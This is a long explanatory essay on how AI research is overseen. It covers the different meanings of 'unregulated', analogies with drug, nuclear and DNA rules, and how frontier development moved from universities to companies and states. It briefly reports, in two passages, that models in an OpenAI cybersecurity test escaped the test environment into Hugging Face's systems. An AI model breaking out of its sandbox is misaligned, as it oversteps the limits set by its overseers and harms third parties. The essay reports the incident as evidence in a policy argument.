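# Is AI research unregulated? Who builds advanced AI, for what purposes, and under what oversight

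## What does it mean to call AI research unregulated?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research designs, builds and tests computer systems that do things people otherwise do by thinking, such as translating a text, writing a program or proving a theorem. Universities, governments and companies all do it. The argument over oversight mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and the frontier developers that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several of these companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions vary, but the term generally means AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people or better. Superintelligence usually means AI that would far exceed people at nearly all such tasks.

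Since the 2010s, when Elon Musk called for regulation and legal scholars wrote of a "regulatory vacuum", critics have said that AI research lacks oversight. The complaint is hard to judge because the people who make it mean at least four different things.

### Four readings of the claim

The strongest reading is that no law applies at all. Semafor's September 2023 interview *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* quotes the letter's author, who had asked AI companies to pause for six months, as saying of American AI rules that "we have none at all" and that "Anyone can do anything they want."

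Calling AI research unregulated is legally wrong, because AI companies answer to the same general law as other companies. The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), an essay by the law professor Zephyr Teachout, lists tort law (the law of compensation for injury), product liability, consumer protection, securities law and criminal law among the rules that already apply to them. State attorneys general have been applying consumer protection, privacy and professional licensing laws to AI, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026). General law can even apply to how a system is made. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how Clearview AI built a face recognition database by copying billions of images from sites such as Facebook. People sued under a 2008 Illinois biometric privacy statute and similar laws elsewhere, and the case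 ended in a $50 million settlement.

A more careful critic may mean that no legislature has written a law specifically for AI. That was nearly true once, but in 2025 US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills, almost twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150, by the count Curl and Rozenshtein cite. Many of the laws they describe deal with uses of AI, such as faked election videos, faked sexual images and automated hiring, and only a few recent statutes address frontier developers directly. The complaint is stronger at the federal level. Software Engineering Daily's *AI Regulation and What Every Tech Company Should Know* (2026) notes that the United States has no equivalent of the European Union's AI Act.

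Or the critic may mean that a company doesn't need anyone's permission before it starts the research. Research could be unregulated in this sense even if the company would have to pay damages for a disaster the work caused.

The remaining possible meaning of "unregulated" is that rules exist but nobody enforces them. A count of enacted statutes includes such laws. Colorado enacted a law against discrimination by automated systems in May 2024, then delayed its provisions until at least June 2026. Federal judges blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because the laws might discourage parody and satire.

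### From an idea to a product

Whether a rule matters also depends on which part of the work it covers. A model begins in basic research, where people look for better methods by testing new network designs or ways of learning on small systems. This research produces knowledge and some code, which they publish or keep as a trade secret.

A training run is the long computation that turns methods into a model. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the run adjusts until the model does well at a task such as predicting the next word of a text. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and work through problems. All this takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Engineers measure the computation used, or compute, in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and the largest runs use more than 10^25 of them, a one followed by 25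 zeros.

Testing overlaps with training. Staff, and sometimes outside specialists, measure what the model can do, including whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. This stage can be risky even though no customer has the model yet. In July 2026, models undergoing an in-house cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke out of the test environment and into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the event publicly and to the European Commission's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

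Internal use means that the company uses the model in its own business, before or without releasing it. The model may write the company's code, run its experiments or help build its successor. A rule that takes effect when a model is sold does not cover internal use, however capable the model is.

A company can release a model to outside users as a service or as open weights. A service runs on computers that the company controls, so the company can watch for misuse, alter the model or switch it off. With open weights, anyone can download the model's parameters and run them, and nobody can recall the copies.

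The last stage is application by others, as when a bank screens borrowers with a released model or a hospital builds one into its records system. Some experts think rules belong only at this stage. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in Willison (2023), allowed that reckless deployment of harmful applications may need regulation, as may monopolistic behaviour, but said that the technology itself needs it no more than databases or transistors do. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, drew a similar line in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate from late 2025, saying that the authorities regulate the restaurant, not the computers it uses to get its ham. This is a good argument where the harm comes from a particular use, but it does not address harm that occurs before anyone outside the company has the model, such as the harm to Hugging Face.

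Oversight can also work through a developer's suppliers. Curl and Rozenshtein trace a chain from chip makers through cloud companies and data suppliers to developers, deployers and end users. They observe that the further upstream a government intervenes, the less precise the intervention is.

### Kinds of oversight

Prior approval forbids an activity until an authority permits it, usually with a licence. Disclosure duties allow the activity but require the company to tell a regulator or the public something, such as that a model exists, what the tests found or that an accident happened. After-the-fact liability leaves the company free to act but makes it answer in court if harm follows. Ball thinks American law should, and largely does, take this last approach to new technology, under which a company may develop and release it as long as the company does not act with gross negligence or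 reckless disregard.

Funders and universities can attach conditions to the money and laboratories they provide. Universities already require an institutional review board to approve studies on human subjects before they start. LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, a short survey of the older debate, records a 2012 proposal by Yampolskiy and Fox for similar boards to evaluate AGI research. Such conditions bind only researchers who need the funding or the laboratories.

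Companies also make voluntary public commitments. Many frontier developers have published a safety framework, which describes the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Britain relies heavily on voluntary cooperation. Its AI Security Institute examines major models before release under voluntary agreements, according to Reuters' *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI* (2026). A minister has said that the government would consider regulating advanced models if this approach proved insufficient.

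Informal government pressure is the least visible kind of regulation. Officials may obtain what no AI statute requires by using contracts, threats or powers that the legislature granted for other purposes. De facto licensing occurs when developers need government consent in practice although no law creates a licence. In The Next Web's *the US is regulating AI with rules nobody can read* (2026), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained that the American situation amounted to "regulation without transparent or complete rules", which implies that the industry is regulated in some form.

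Proposals for new American law mostly leave out informal regulation. *AI Regulation*, a Stanford essay, assesses the four dominant proposals (disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing) and warns that a proposal may not address the harm that prompted it.

### When is a rule effective?

No kind of oversight works merely because of its form. An agency can grant a licence to everyone who asks, and a promise can bind a company tightly if breaking it would drive away customers. A rule is effective if it meets four conditions:

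1. It covers the actor and the stage of work in question.
2. It demands something that could change conduct.
3. An outsider can check whether the actor complies.
4. A breach is costly.

Bad definitions often make laws cover the wrong things. In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of "high-performance computers", with an initial threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review on the Institute for Law & AI's website, reports that ordinary computers kept passing the threshold, so officials had to revise it six times within a decade. Several current AI laws run the same risk because they define a frontier developer by compute and revenue.

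A regulation has to require something specific. If a law requires a company to publish a safety plan but doesn't specify what the plan must contain, the company can comply with a page of generalities. Someone outside the company also has to be able to check compliance, because a company that alone holds the evidence also decides what counts as compliance.

The expected cost of breaking a rule depends on the chance of being caught as well as the size of the penalty. A company that cares only about money will comply when the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection is greater than the gain from the breach. A $10 million fine with a one-in-ten chance of detection therefore deters such a company no more than a $1 million fine that is certain to be imposed, and $1 million is little to a company with billions in revenue.

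The four conditions determine only whether a rule is binding. A rule could meet all of them and still do more harm than good.

### Drugs, nuclear plants and recombinant DNA

People who want stricter AI rules often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress gave the agency the power to review medicines before sale in 1938, after an untested liquid medicine poisoned patients across the country the year before. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* treats that law as the start of the modern FDA.

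That law regulated the sale of drugs but barely restricted testing, which mattered in the case of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who leads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against dangers from advanced AI, told Ball that thalidomide had injured more than 100,000 American babies. The true figure is about 17, compared with some 10,000 worldwide, because the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to clear the drug for sale. It still reached American patients because the distributor had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors as a trial, which required no permission at the time. Congress tightened control over testing in 1962.

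Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company must send the FDA its laboratory and animal data and wait 30 days, during which the agency can block the trial. A review board must also approve the trial. These rules cover the actor and the risky stage, and they change conduct because a company without data cannot begin. The FDA can inspect trial sites, and developers must hand over what the AI Now Institute (2024) calls "troves of internal documentation". A company that breaks the rules may lose years of sales or face prosecution. Drug law thus meets all four conditions from the first human dose onward, but it mostly does not cover basic research. The chemist who invents the molecule, for example, needs no permission from the FDA.

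The rules for nuclear power are stricter still. Nobody may build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, though a physicist can design a reactor on paper without it. The commission stations inspectors at operating plants, and it can fine the owner or order a shutdown. Tegmark said the law requires only that a company show by calculation that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years, and then lets it choose any design it likes. Ball correctly replied that the practice is far more complicated. The number comes from the commission's own safety guidelines, and applicants must also meet many engineering requirements.

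Recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different sources, is the closest of the three to AI research because its rules govern the laboratory work itself. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in 1976 after scientists warned about the dangers of their own experiments. An institution that takes NIH money for such work must apply the guidelines to all its recombinant DNA research, including projects the NIH doesn't fund, or risk losing its funding. A biosafety committee with at least two outside members reviews the experiments, a few of the riskiest need federal approval before they begin, and the institution must report serious accidents.

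For a university, the guidelines meet all four conditions. For most private firms they are voluntary, except in places such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, where local law made them binding. The pause letter called for AI to "copy what biologists have done". Copying the NIH guidelines literally would bind university departments but not companies funded only by investors and customers.

Ball has a more general objection to all such comparisons. Aviation regulators ask manufacturers for positive statements about parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, rather than proof that a plane will never crash. It is unclear what the equivalent would be for a system that can do almost anything. Ball also expects that industries threatened by AI would use a regulator with such a broad remit to fight the technology. Tegmark would have the regulator name the harms that society will not accept and require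 the company to persuade independent experts that the risk is small enough. They disagree about what a rule should require, but neither doubts that companies could be made to get permission in advance.

### The sandwich shop

The popular form of the complaint is that a sandwich is more regulated than AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2025) made the comparison early, in *The Catastrophic Risks of AI*, a TED talk of 8 April, according to Video Highlight's summary. In June, a Times Union commentary, *We regulate taco carts more than artificial intelligence* (2025), pointed out that a taco seller in New York needs a licence, a food safety course and an inspection. Tegmark has done the most to spread the comparison. It appears in the debate with Ball and, as "less regulated than restaurants", in Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*.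 The blog worldspiritsockpuppet credits it to Tegmark in *Why is AI so unregulated*. By October 2026, Brad Smith of Microsoft was making a similar comparison with milk and washing machines.

Tegmark makes this claim most fully in Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card* (2025). He begins by saying that AI is "basically not regulated at all", but his example is narrower. The owner of a new sandwich shop near Times Square must have a health inspector check the kitchen for rats before selling the first sandwich, whereas a company about to release superintelligence would need neither an inspection nor approval. The example supports reading "unregulated" as meaning that AI companies need no permission beforehand. It isn't evidence that they are outside the law, and Ball said that a developer whose release caused deaths or loss of property would face civil suits.

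Tegmark asked in reply whom the company would pay if everyone were dead. Ball granted the point for extreme cases. If a model helped cause a pandemic with damages of a hundred trillion dollars, a lawsuit would bankrupt the developer and still leave the victims short. Teachout thinks liability works earlier than this, through the capital markets, because the securities regulator can stop a share offering that conceals a grave danger and investors will avoid a company that admits one. But so far, investors have kept funding AI companies even though the companies, as Teachout's own essay says, have been loudly announcing catastrophic risks. Free-market writers such as Chisholm (2026), in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, also want to start from existing law, which is reasonable for ordinary injuries. The lack of prior approval is a real gap, however, for harm larger than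 any company's assets.

People who make this comparison seldom mention that the owner may try out any recipe in private until the inspector comes, before the first sale. An AI inspector on the same terms would check a model before release but would have no say over the training run, the tests or the company's internal use. An inspector with those powers would have had no say over the test in which OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems.

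## Who built advanced AI in the 2010s, and who builds it now?

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won by a wide margin at ImageNet, a yearly contest in which programs identify the objects in photographs. Their program, AlexNet, used deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers of simple units. They trained it in less than a week on two video-game graphics cards, so almost any university could have afforded the experiment. Within about six months Google had bought the small company the three had founded, and all three went to work at Google.

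Much of the work behind today's frontier AI began at universities such as the University of Toronto, before most companies took an interest. By the early 2020s, a few companies were training nearly all the largest models, often with people they had hired from those universities.

### The laboratories of the 2010s

Six organisations outside the universities did much of the best-known work of the 2010s. The sizes below are approximate, and hard to compare because some include engineers who worked on products.

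| Laboratory | Started | Owner | Rough size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Research | 1991 | Microsoft | About 1,000 researchers, in all of computer science |
| DeepMind | 2010 | Independent until Google bought it in 2014 | About 400 staff in 2016 |
| Google Brain | 2011 | Google | Three people at first, hundreds by 2019 |
| Baidu's deep learning institute | 2013 | Baidu, the Chinese search company | About 1,300 in Baidu's whole AI group in 2017 |
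| Facebook AI Research | 2013 | Facebook, now Meta | Low hundreds in the late 2010s |
| OpenAI | 2015 | A nonprofit, with a for-profit arm from 2019 | 52 staff in 2016 |

Google Brain began as a part-time project of Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado of Google and Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London to build artificial general intelligence. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. DeepMind kept considerable independence after Google bought it in 2014, so Google had two separate AI laboratories until it merged them in 2023. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI partly as a counterweight to Google.

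The main university groups were much smaller, typically a few professors and their students. Hinton had taught at Toronto since 1987, Yoshua Bengio at Montreal since 1993 and Yann LeCun at New York University since 2003. All three had worked on neural networks when most of the field considered them a dead end. Stanford has had an AI laboratory since the early 1960s, and Fei-Fei Li's group there ran the ImageNet contest. At Berkeley, Pieter Abbeel used deep learning to teach robots to handle objects.

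Companies and universities shared some of the same leading researchers. Hinton divided his time between Toronto and Google, and LeCun ran Facebook's laboratory while remaining a professor in New York. Ng went from Stanford to Google and then to Baidu, and Abbeel spent time at OpenAI. Bengio was unusual among the best-known professors in staying at a university throughout.

### Two surveys of AGI projects

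The most systematic attempts to list everyone who was trying to build AGI came from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small American think tank. The first was Seth Baum's 2017 paper, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. Baum went through 11 earlier technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings and two online lists, and searched the web by keyword. He recorded seven attributes of each project: the type of institution, whether it published its code, its military connections, its countries, its stated goals, its engagement with safety and its size.

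Baum found 45 projects in 30 countries. Most were in companies or universities, most published code, and most were in the United States. The three largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European academic effort to simulate the brain. All six projects based in China were small, though some belonged to organisations that could have expanded them quickly.

*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the first survey with a wider search. It added Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and followed up suggestions from readers of the first survey. It counted a project as active if there had been any public sign of activity in the previous three years, such as a paper or a change to its website. It found 72 projects in 37 countries.

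Nearly all of the rise from 45 to 72 projects came from a better search rather than from growth. Of the 39 projects new to the second survey, 24 had already been active in 2017, but Baum had missed them. Fitzgerald and colleagues corrected the 2017 count to 70 projects, of which 57 were still active in 2020. They also reclassified the older projects by their newer rules, so the columns below are comparable.

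| | The 45 projects of the first survey | All 70 known to be active in 2017 | The 72 active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with a project or partner | 30 | 36 | 37 |
| Private corporation | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| University | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Public corporation | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Nonprofit | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| No institution | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Code openly available | 25 | 32 | 33 |
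| Code on request | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Known military connection | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Goal: benefit humanity | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Goal: advance knowledge | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Goal: profit | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Active on safety | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Acknowledges safety issues only | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Dismisses safety concerns | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| No known position on safety | 26 | 39 | 38 |
| About 50 or more staff | 4 | 4 | 4 |

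Some projects belong to two types of institution or have several stated goals, so the rows for institutions and goals add up to more than the number of projects. The table omits a few rarer goals. In 2020, five projects aimed to benefit advanced artificial or enhanced beings, three to protect ecosystems and three to help animals. Eighteen had no stated goal that the researchers could classify.

Of the 72 projects, 32 were based in the United States, five in China, four in Britain, and three each in Australia, Canada, Russia and Switzerland. Twenty projects worked in more than one country. Six of those operated in both the United States and China, which led Fitzgerald and colleagues to describe the two countries' relationship in this field as more cooperative than competitive.

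The stated goal was mostly to help humanity in company projects and to advance knowledge in university projects. Companies were also somewhat more likely to discuss safety, with 19 of the 42 purely corporate projects doing so, compared with 5 of the 13 purely academic ones. But these results depend on what the projects chose to publish. Only three projects named profit as a goal, although 45 were at least partly in for-profit companies, and the researchers warned that the number pursuing profit was probably higher. They established that nine projects had military connections, mostly grants for basic research, and that two had none, but they could not tell for the other 61.

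### What the surveys missed

The most serious weakness of the surveys is that Fitzgerald and colleagues left out groups that worked only on deep learning and related methods, unless those groups explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. They did this because so many people were using deep learning by then that nobody could have examined each project. They also pointed out that experts disagreed about whether deep learning could ever lead to AGI.

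This rule excluded Google Brain from the 72 because the researchers judged that it worked mainly on narrow AI, meaning systems for particular tasks. None of the five university groups described above is on the list either, and Facebook appears only through CommAI, one of its laboratory's projects. The list does include several projects that were apparently one person's hobby. Each of these counts as one project, as does DeepMind, although the largest projects had more than 100 times as many staff as the smallest. Thirty of the 72 had about five people or fewer.

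The omission of Google Brain matters because its researchers, with colleagues elsewhere in Google, published the Transformer in 2017. This network design compares every word of a passage with the others at the same time. Earlier language networks mostly processed one word at a time, which made them slow to train. Engineers could train a Transformer on thousands of chips at once, and the design became the basis of nearly all large language models, including those behind ChatGPT.

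Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, tried to measure where such advances came from. They took the ten largest language models for which developers had published enough detail, listed the technical innovations in each and traced each one to the first paper that described it. Google's innovations, not counting DeepMind's, appeared most often. OpenAI's appeared about a third as often, followed by Meta's and DeepMind's. Someone who relied on GCRI's list to find out who was advancing AI would therefore have missed the largest contributor by this measure.

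However, Cottier and colleagues' account is also incomplete, because they compared only companies. For example, they credit Google with layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a manageable range during training. Two of its three inventors were at the University of Toronto, and the third, Hinton, worked for both Toronto and Google. The Transformer also depends on attention, a method Bengio's group in Montreal had introduced for machine translation in 2014. So the ideas behind today's models came at least as much from Google Brain and the universities as from the two companies that had announced they were building AGI.

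The rule about deep learning also shows that a project's self-description is an unreliable test of whether it is working on AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues found another 39 projects that claimed some connection with AGI but showed little or no sign of working on it, including a program for playing checkers. They suspected that some of these used the term to attract attention. A company that wanted to avoid attention could have worked on AGI without using the term.

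The surveys also relied on public sources, mostly in English. Six of the projects in the second survey had been running in 2017 without being publicly visible, and the researchers guessed that about the same number were hidden in 2020. The figure of five Chinese projects for 2020 is almost certainly too low, but nobody knows by how much. Cottier and colleagues found that Huawei and Tencent ranked fourth and sixth among companies in the number of AI publications from 2010 to 2023, although other researchers seldom cited their work. They added that much Chinese research appears in places that Western databases do not cover.

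### How the work moved into companies

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published the best-known measurements of the shift towards companies in the journal *Science* in 2023. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, an article from the same research project, gives the main results:

- Companies produced 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021.
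- At ten leading AI conferences, 22% of papers had at least one author from a company in 2000, and 38% did in 2020.
- On 20 standard tests of AI performance, companies had the leading model 26% of the time in 2013 and 90% of the time in 2022, either alone or with a university.
- In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in companies. By 2020 almost 70% did.

Companies took over building the largest and best-performing models, but not AI research in general. In 2020 most papers at the leading conferences still had no author from a company, and a paper counts as partly industrial even if only one of its ten authors was a company intern.

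The most important cause was the cost of compute. Researchers had found that neural networks became more capable when they were larger and trained for longer, which favoured whoever could pay for the chips. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs at OpenAI and Meta grew about a million-fold in six years, or tenfold a year. The average for notable AI systems grew about 4,000-fold in the same period, or fourfold a year. Universities could not keep up with either rate. In Canada, academic demand for AI chips on the national computing platform rose 25-fold after 2013, and in recent years the platform could meet only a fifth of it. For image recognition, the average company model in 2021 was 29 times as large as the average university model.

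Public funding was small by comparison. Brookings notes that US federal agencies spent or planned to spend about $1.5 billion on AI in 2021, roughly what Google spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. Donations were also too small for OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit that relied on them. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft to pay for the computers and staff it wanted.

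Salaries also drew researchers to companies. OpenAI, which was still a charity, paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, according to its tax filing. DeepMind's staff costs that year averaged about $345,000 per employee. Few universities could offer professors anything close to that, and even professors who did not care about money might have moved to use the companies' computers. According to Brookings, companies hired AI faculty from American universities at eight times the 2006 rate. These departures also left universities with fewer people to teach future researchers.

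Data is the weakest part of the explanation. Companies with many users do collect far more data than any university. Brookings gives the example of WhatsApp, whose users sent about 100 billion messages a day in 2020, but WhatsApp encrypts its messages, so its owner, Facebook, could not simply train a model on them. The data that mattered most in the 2010s was often free. Academics assembled the ImageNet photographs, and the first large language models learned mainly from web pages that anyone could download. Private data has become more valuable since then, because companies now learn from how hundreds of millions of people use their chatbots.

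This matters more because universities have not kept basic research and left the expensive engineering to companies, as happens with medicines. *Study*, an article by Eastwood for MIT's business school, reports Thompson's explanation of why AI is different. A university can identify a drug target at a reasonable cost and leave the clinical trials to a company. But a researcher who wants to add an ability to a system such as ChatGPT has to work on the whole model, because "you can't break it apart in an easy way". The Transformer was basic research, and companies put it into products almost at once.

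### Is size a good measure?

A critic could object that the rise from 11% to 96% measures only the size of models. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson counted parameters as a rough guide to how capable a model was. A count of the largest models will always favour the organisations with the most money, even if the ideas came from somewhere else. AlexNet and attention, for example, were hugely influential, and both came from universities with small budgets.

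Size has also become a poorer guide to capability. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think, a model from a Seattle nonprofit. It has almost 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several tests, largely because its developers chose their training data more carefully. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the number of parameters in their leading models, so nobody outside those companies could repeat the calculation accurately today.

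The objection is right about influence, but it doesn't show that universities are still at the frontier. The figures for test performance, which don't depend on size, moved in the same direction. For oversight, who makes the most capable systems matters more than who invented the methods, because the dangers that worry critics come mostly from those systems.

### The leading developers in 2026

Stanford HAI counted 95 notable AI models from 2025, using a list that the research group Epoch AI maintains. Companies working alone made 87 of them, or almost 92%. Companies and universities made five together, universities alone made one, and other organisations made two. Five companies made more than half of the models: OpenAI (19), Google (12), Alibaba (11), Anthropic (7) and xAI (5).

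Epoch AI's staff choose the models by hand, for reasons such as a record test result, historical importance or many citations, so the list does not include every model. A company with more models on the list does not necessarily have the best one. Alibaba had more notable models than Anthropic in 2025, but Quartz, citing the same Stanford study, reported that Anthropic's best model was ahead of every Chinese competitor in March 2026.

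Google, a leading developer in the 2010s, is still among the leaders, while some others now produce fewer notable models. Google made 191 notable models between 2014 and 2025, more than twice as many as any other organisation, and has merged its laboratories into Google DeepMind. Meta came second with 86 but had only three in 2025. Baidu had one that year, and Microsoft, with 42 since 2014, is not among the 20 organisations that the Stanford report lists for 2025. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, and xAI, which Musk started in 2023, did not exist when GCRI made its surveys.

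Ranking developers by computing power gives a similar list of leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the developers with the most in 2025 and 2026 were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. Epoch AI has to estimate these figures because developers rarely say which chips they have, and its estimates for Google and Meta are especially uncertain. It also started with American companies because it knows them best.

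Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025, and the combined share of these five developers at probably less than half. The rest runs other companies' products, recommendation systems and smaller models. The five developers' combined share was growing, however, and could become much larger within a few years.

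Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Google also competes with Anthropic. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

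A few companies control frontier AI, as critics have long complained, but the companies that train the models only partly overlap with those that own the computers.

### Chinese and open-weight developers

The biggest change since the GCRI surveys has been China's progress. In 2023 Cottier and colleagues concluded that China's leading companies were well behind their American rivals in research impact, and they were unsure whether more compute would be enough to close the gap. By 2025 China was producing 30 notable models a year, compared with 50 in the United States and five in third-placed South Korea. Quartz reported that Anthropic's lead over the best Chinese model in March 2026 was only 2.7 percentage points, and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. A small difference in test scores can still represent months of work, but China's AI development has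 grown well beyond the five mostly small projects that GCRI found there in 2020.

Besides Alibaba, the Chinese companies on the 2025 list include DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund; TikTok's owner, ByteDance; and the start-ups Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai. Private investors put about 23 times as much money into American AI ($285.9 billion) as into Chinese AI ($12.4 billion), though these figures leave out state funds, which have been important in China.

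Most of these Chinese companies publish open weights for at least some of their models, as do several American organisations, including Nvidia and the Seattle institute that made OLMo. Models with unrestricted open weights were the second most common kind of notable release in 2025, after models that companies offer only as a service.

Open weights have brought many more people into AI development. From 2023 to 2025, yearly uploads of new models to the hosting site Hugging Face more than tripled. Stanford HAI reports that Google and Meta once made a large part of the most popular models there but now account for a small share of downloads. Much of the rest comes from online communities and individuals with no stated affiliation. GitHub now holds 5.6 million AI projects.

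These numbers are weak evidence of who can build a frontier model from scratch. People who upload a model have often just trained an existing one a little further for a special purpose, which may cost a few hundred dollars. Downloads measure popularity, and small models are the most popular because they run on ordinary computers. A few dozen organisations carry out large training runs, and a very large number of people modify the resulting models.

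### What universities still contribute

Universities still produce most AI publications, accounting for 68% in 2024, compared with 12% from government institutions and 11% from companies, according to Stanford HAI. The total rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024. Chinese institutions now publish more than those of any other country. Their researchers contributed to 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021, while the American number fell from 64 to 46. These counts exclude companies' unpublished discoveries, an omission that matters more as the leading developers publish less.

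Universities also train the people companies hire, and here the trend of the 2010s has partly reversed. *AI in Academia* (Boston, 2026) reports that industry's share of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada peaked at 77% in 2022. In 2024 it was 62.75%, and almost 32% went to academic jobs, according to Stanford HAI. A summary in Stanford HAI's education chapter describes industry's share as flat, but these figures show that the share fell while the number stayed flat. Companies hired about as many new PhDs in 2024 as in 2022, and universities absorbed all the growth. The total grew by 22% over those two years, so for every 100 new PhDs in 2022 there were 122 in 2024, and about 77 went to companies in each year.

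Academics can also examine systems that companies would rather not criticise themselves. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, showed that commercial face recognition programs made more mistakes with women and darker-skinned people. They could do this cheaply because they only needed to run the programs on a set of photographs. Brookings warns that academics will find it harder to explain why a large modern model behaves as it does if they can neither examine its inner workings nor afford to build something similar.

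Universities are now a much less important place to apply rules to frontier AI. Yampolskiy and Fox had mainly universities in mind when they proposed review boards for AGI research. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues still saw a significant role for such boards, but a smaller one than before because the number of academic projects had fallen from 21 to 15 in three years. University boards could have reviewed about six of the 95 notable models of 2025, one made by a university alone and five made by universities with companies.

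## What part have governments and militaries played in the research?

Governments built few, if any, of the notable models of 2025. But public money paid for much of the university research behind them, and armed forces now use the results.

A state can take part in AI research in four ways, each with its own kind of control:

- A funder pays other people to do research and can attach conditions to the money.
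- A customer buys a finished system and can bargain over the terms.
- The owner of a laboratory decides what its staff work on.
- The builder of a frontier system holds the model itself, and nobody outside that government can inspect it without permission.

### Public money in the 2010s

The US government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research and development in 2015 and expected to spend $1.2 billion in 2016, according to a 2016 report by the NSTC Committee on Technology, a group of senior officials advising the White House. The committee expected the private sector to be "the main engine of progress on AI". It wanted public money to go mainly into basic research, which companies underfund because others share the benefits.

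Part of the federal money reached universities through the Office of Naval Research and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA pays for risky long-term projects and has supported AI since the 1960s. In 2018 it announced AI Next, a programme worth more than $2 billion over five years. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that a cluster of American university projects on AGI had military grants.

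Grants to researchers outside their survey mattered more for today's models. In 2015 John Schulman, Pieter Abbeel and others at Berkeley published a more stable way for a program to learn by trial and error, and thanked the Navy, DARPA and the Army for funding. Schulman, a founder of OpenAI, later simplified the method with colleagues there, and OpenAI used the simpler version to train ChatGPT. The military had no special claim on the Berkeley work because it was published and anyone could use it.

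Estimates of military AI spending depend heavily on what is counted. The Future of Life Institute published *Pentagon Seeks $12 -$15 Billion for AI Weapons Research* (Conn, 2015), but the Reuters sentence it quotes is about money for war gaming, experiments and demonstrations of technology in general. Acquisition Talk (2019), a blog on defence purchasing, cites a Bloomberg estimate of just over $4 billion for AI in the Pentagon's 2020 budget request, while the Pentagon's own figure was $927 million. The budget had no separate line for AI, so analysts had to pick projects out of many programmes.

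Europe's largest effort was the Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million. It produced brain maps and experimental computers but contributed little to the language models that now lead the field.

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a national AI plan in July 2017. It aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion). That figure is a target for the industry's output, though people sometimes quote it as a budget. Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of Georgetown University estimated in 2019 that the Chinese government was spending a few billion dollars a year on civilian and military AI research combined. State institutes such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation did some of the work. The science ministry also named Baidu, Alibaba,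 Tencent and the speech recognition company iFlytek to a "national team", each with its own field to develop.

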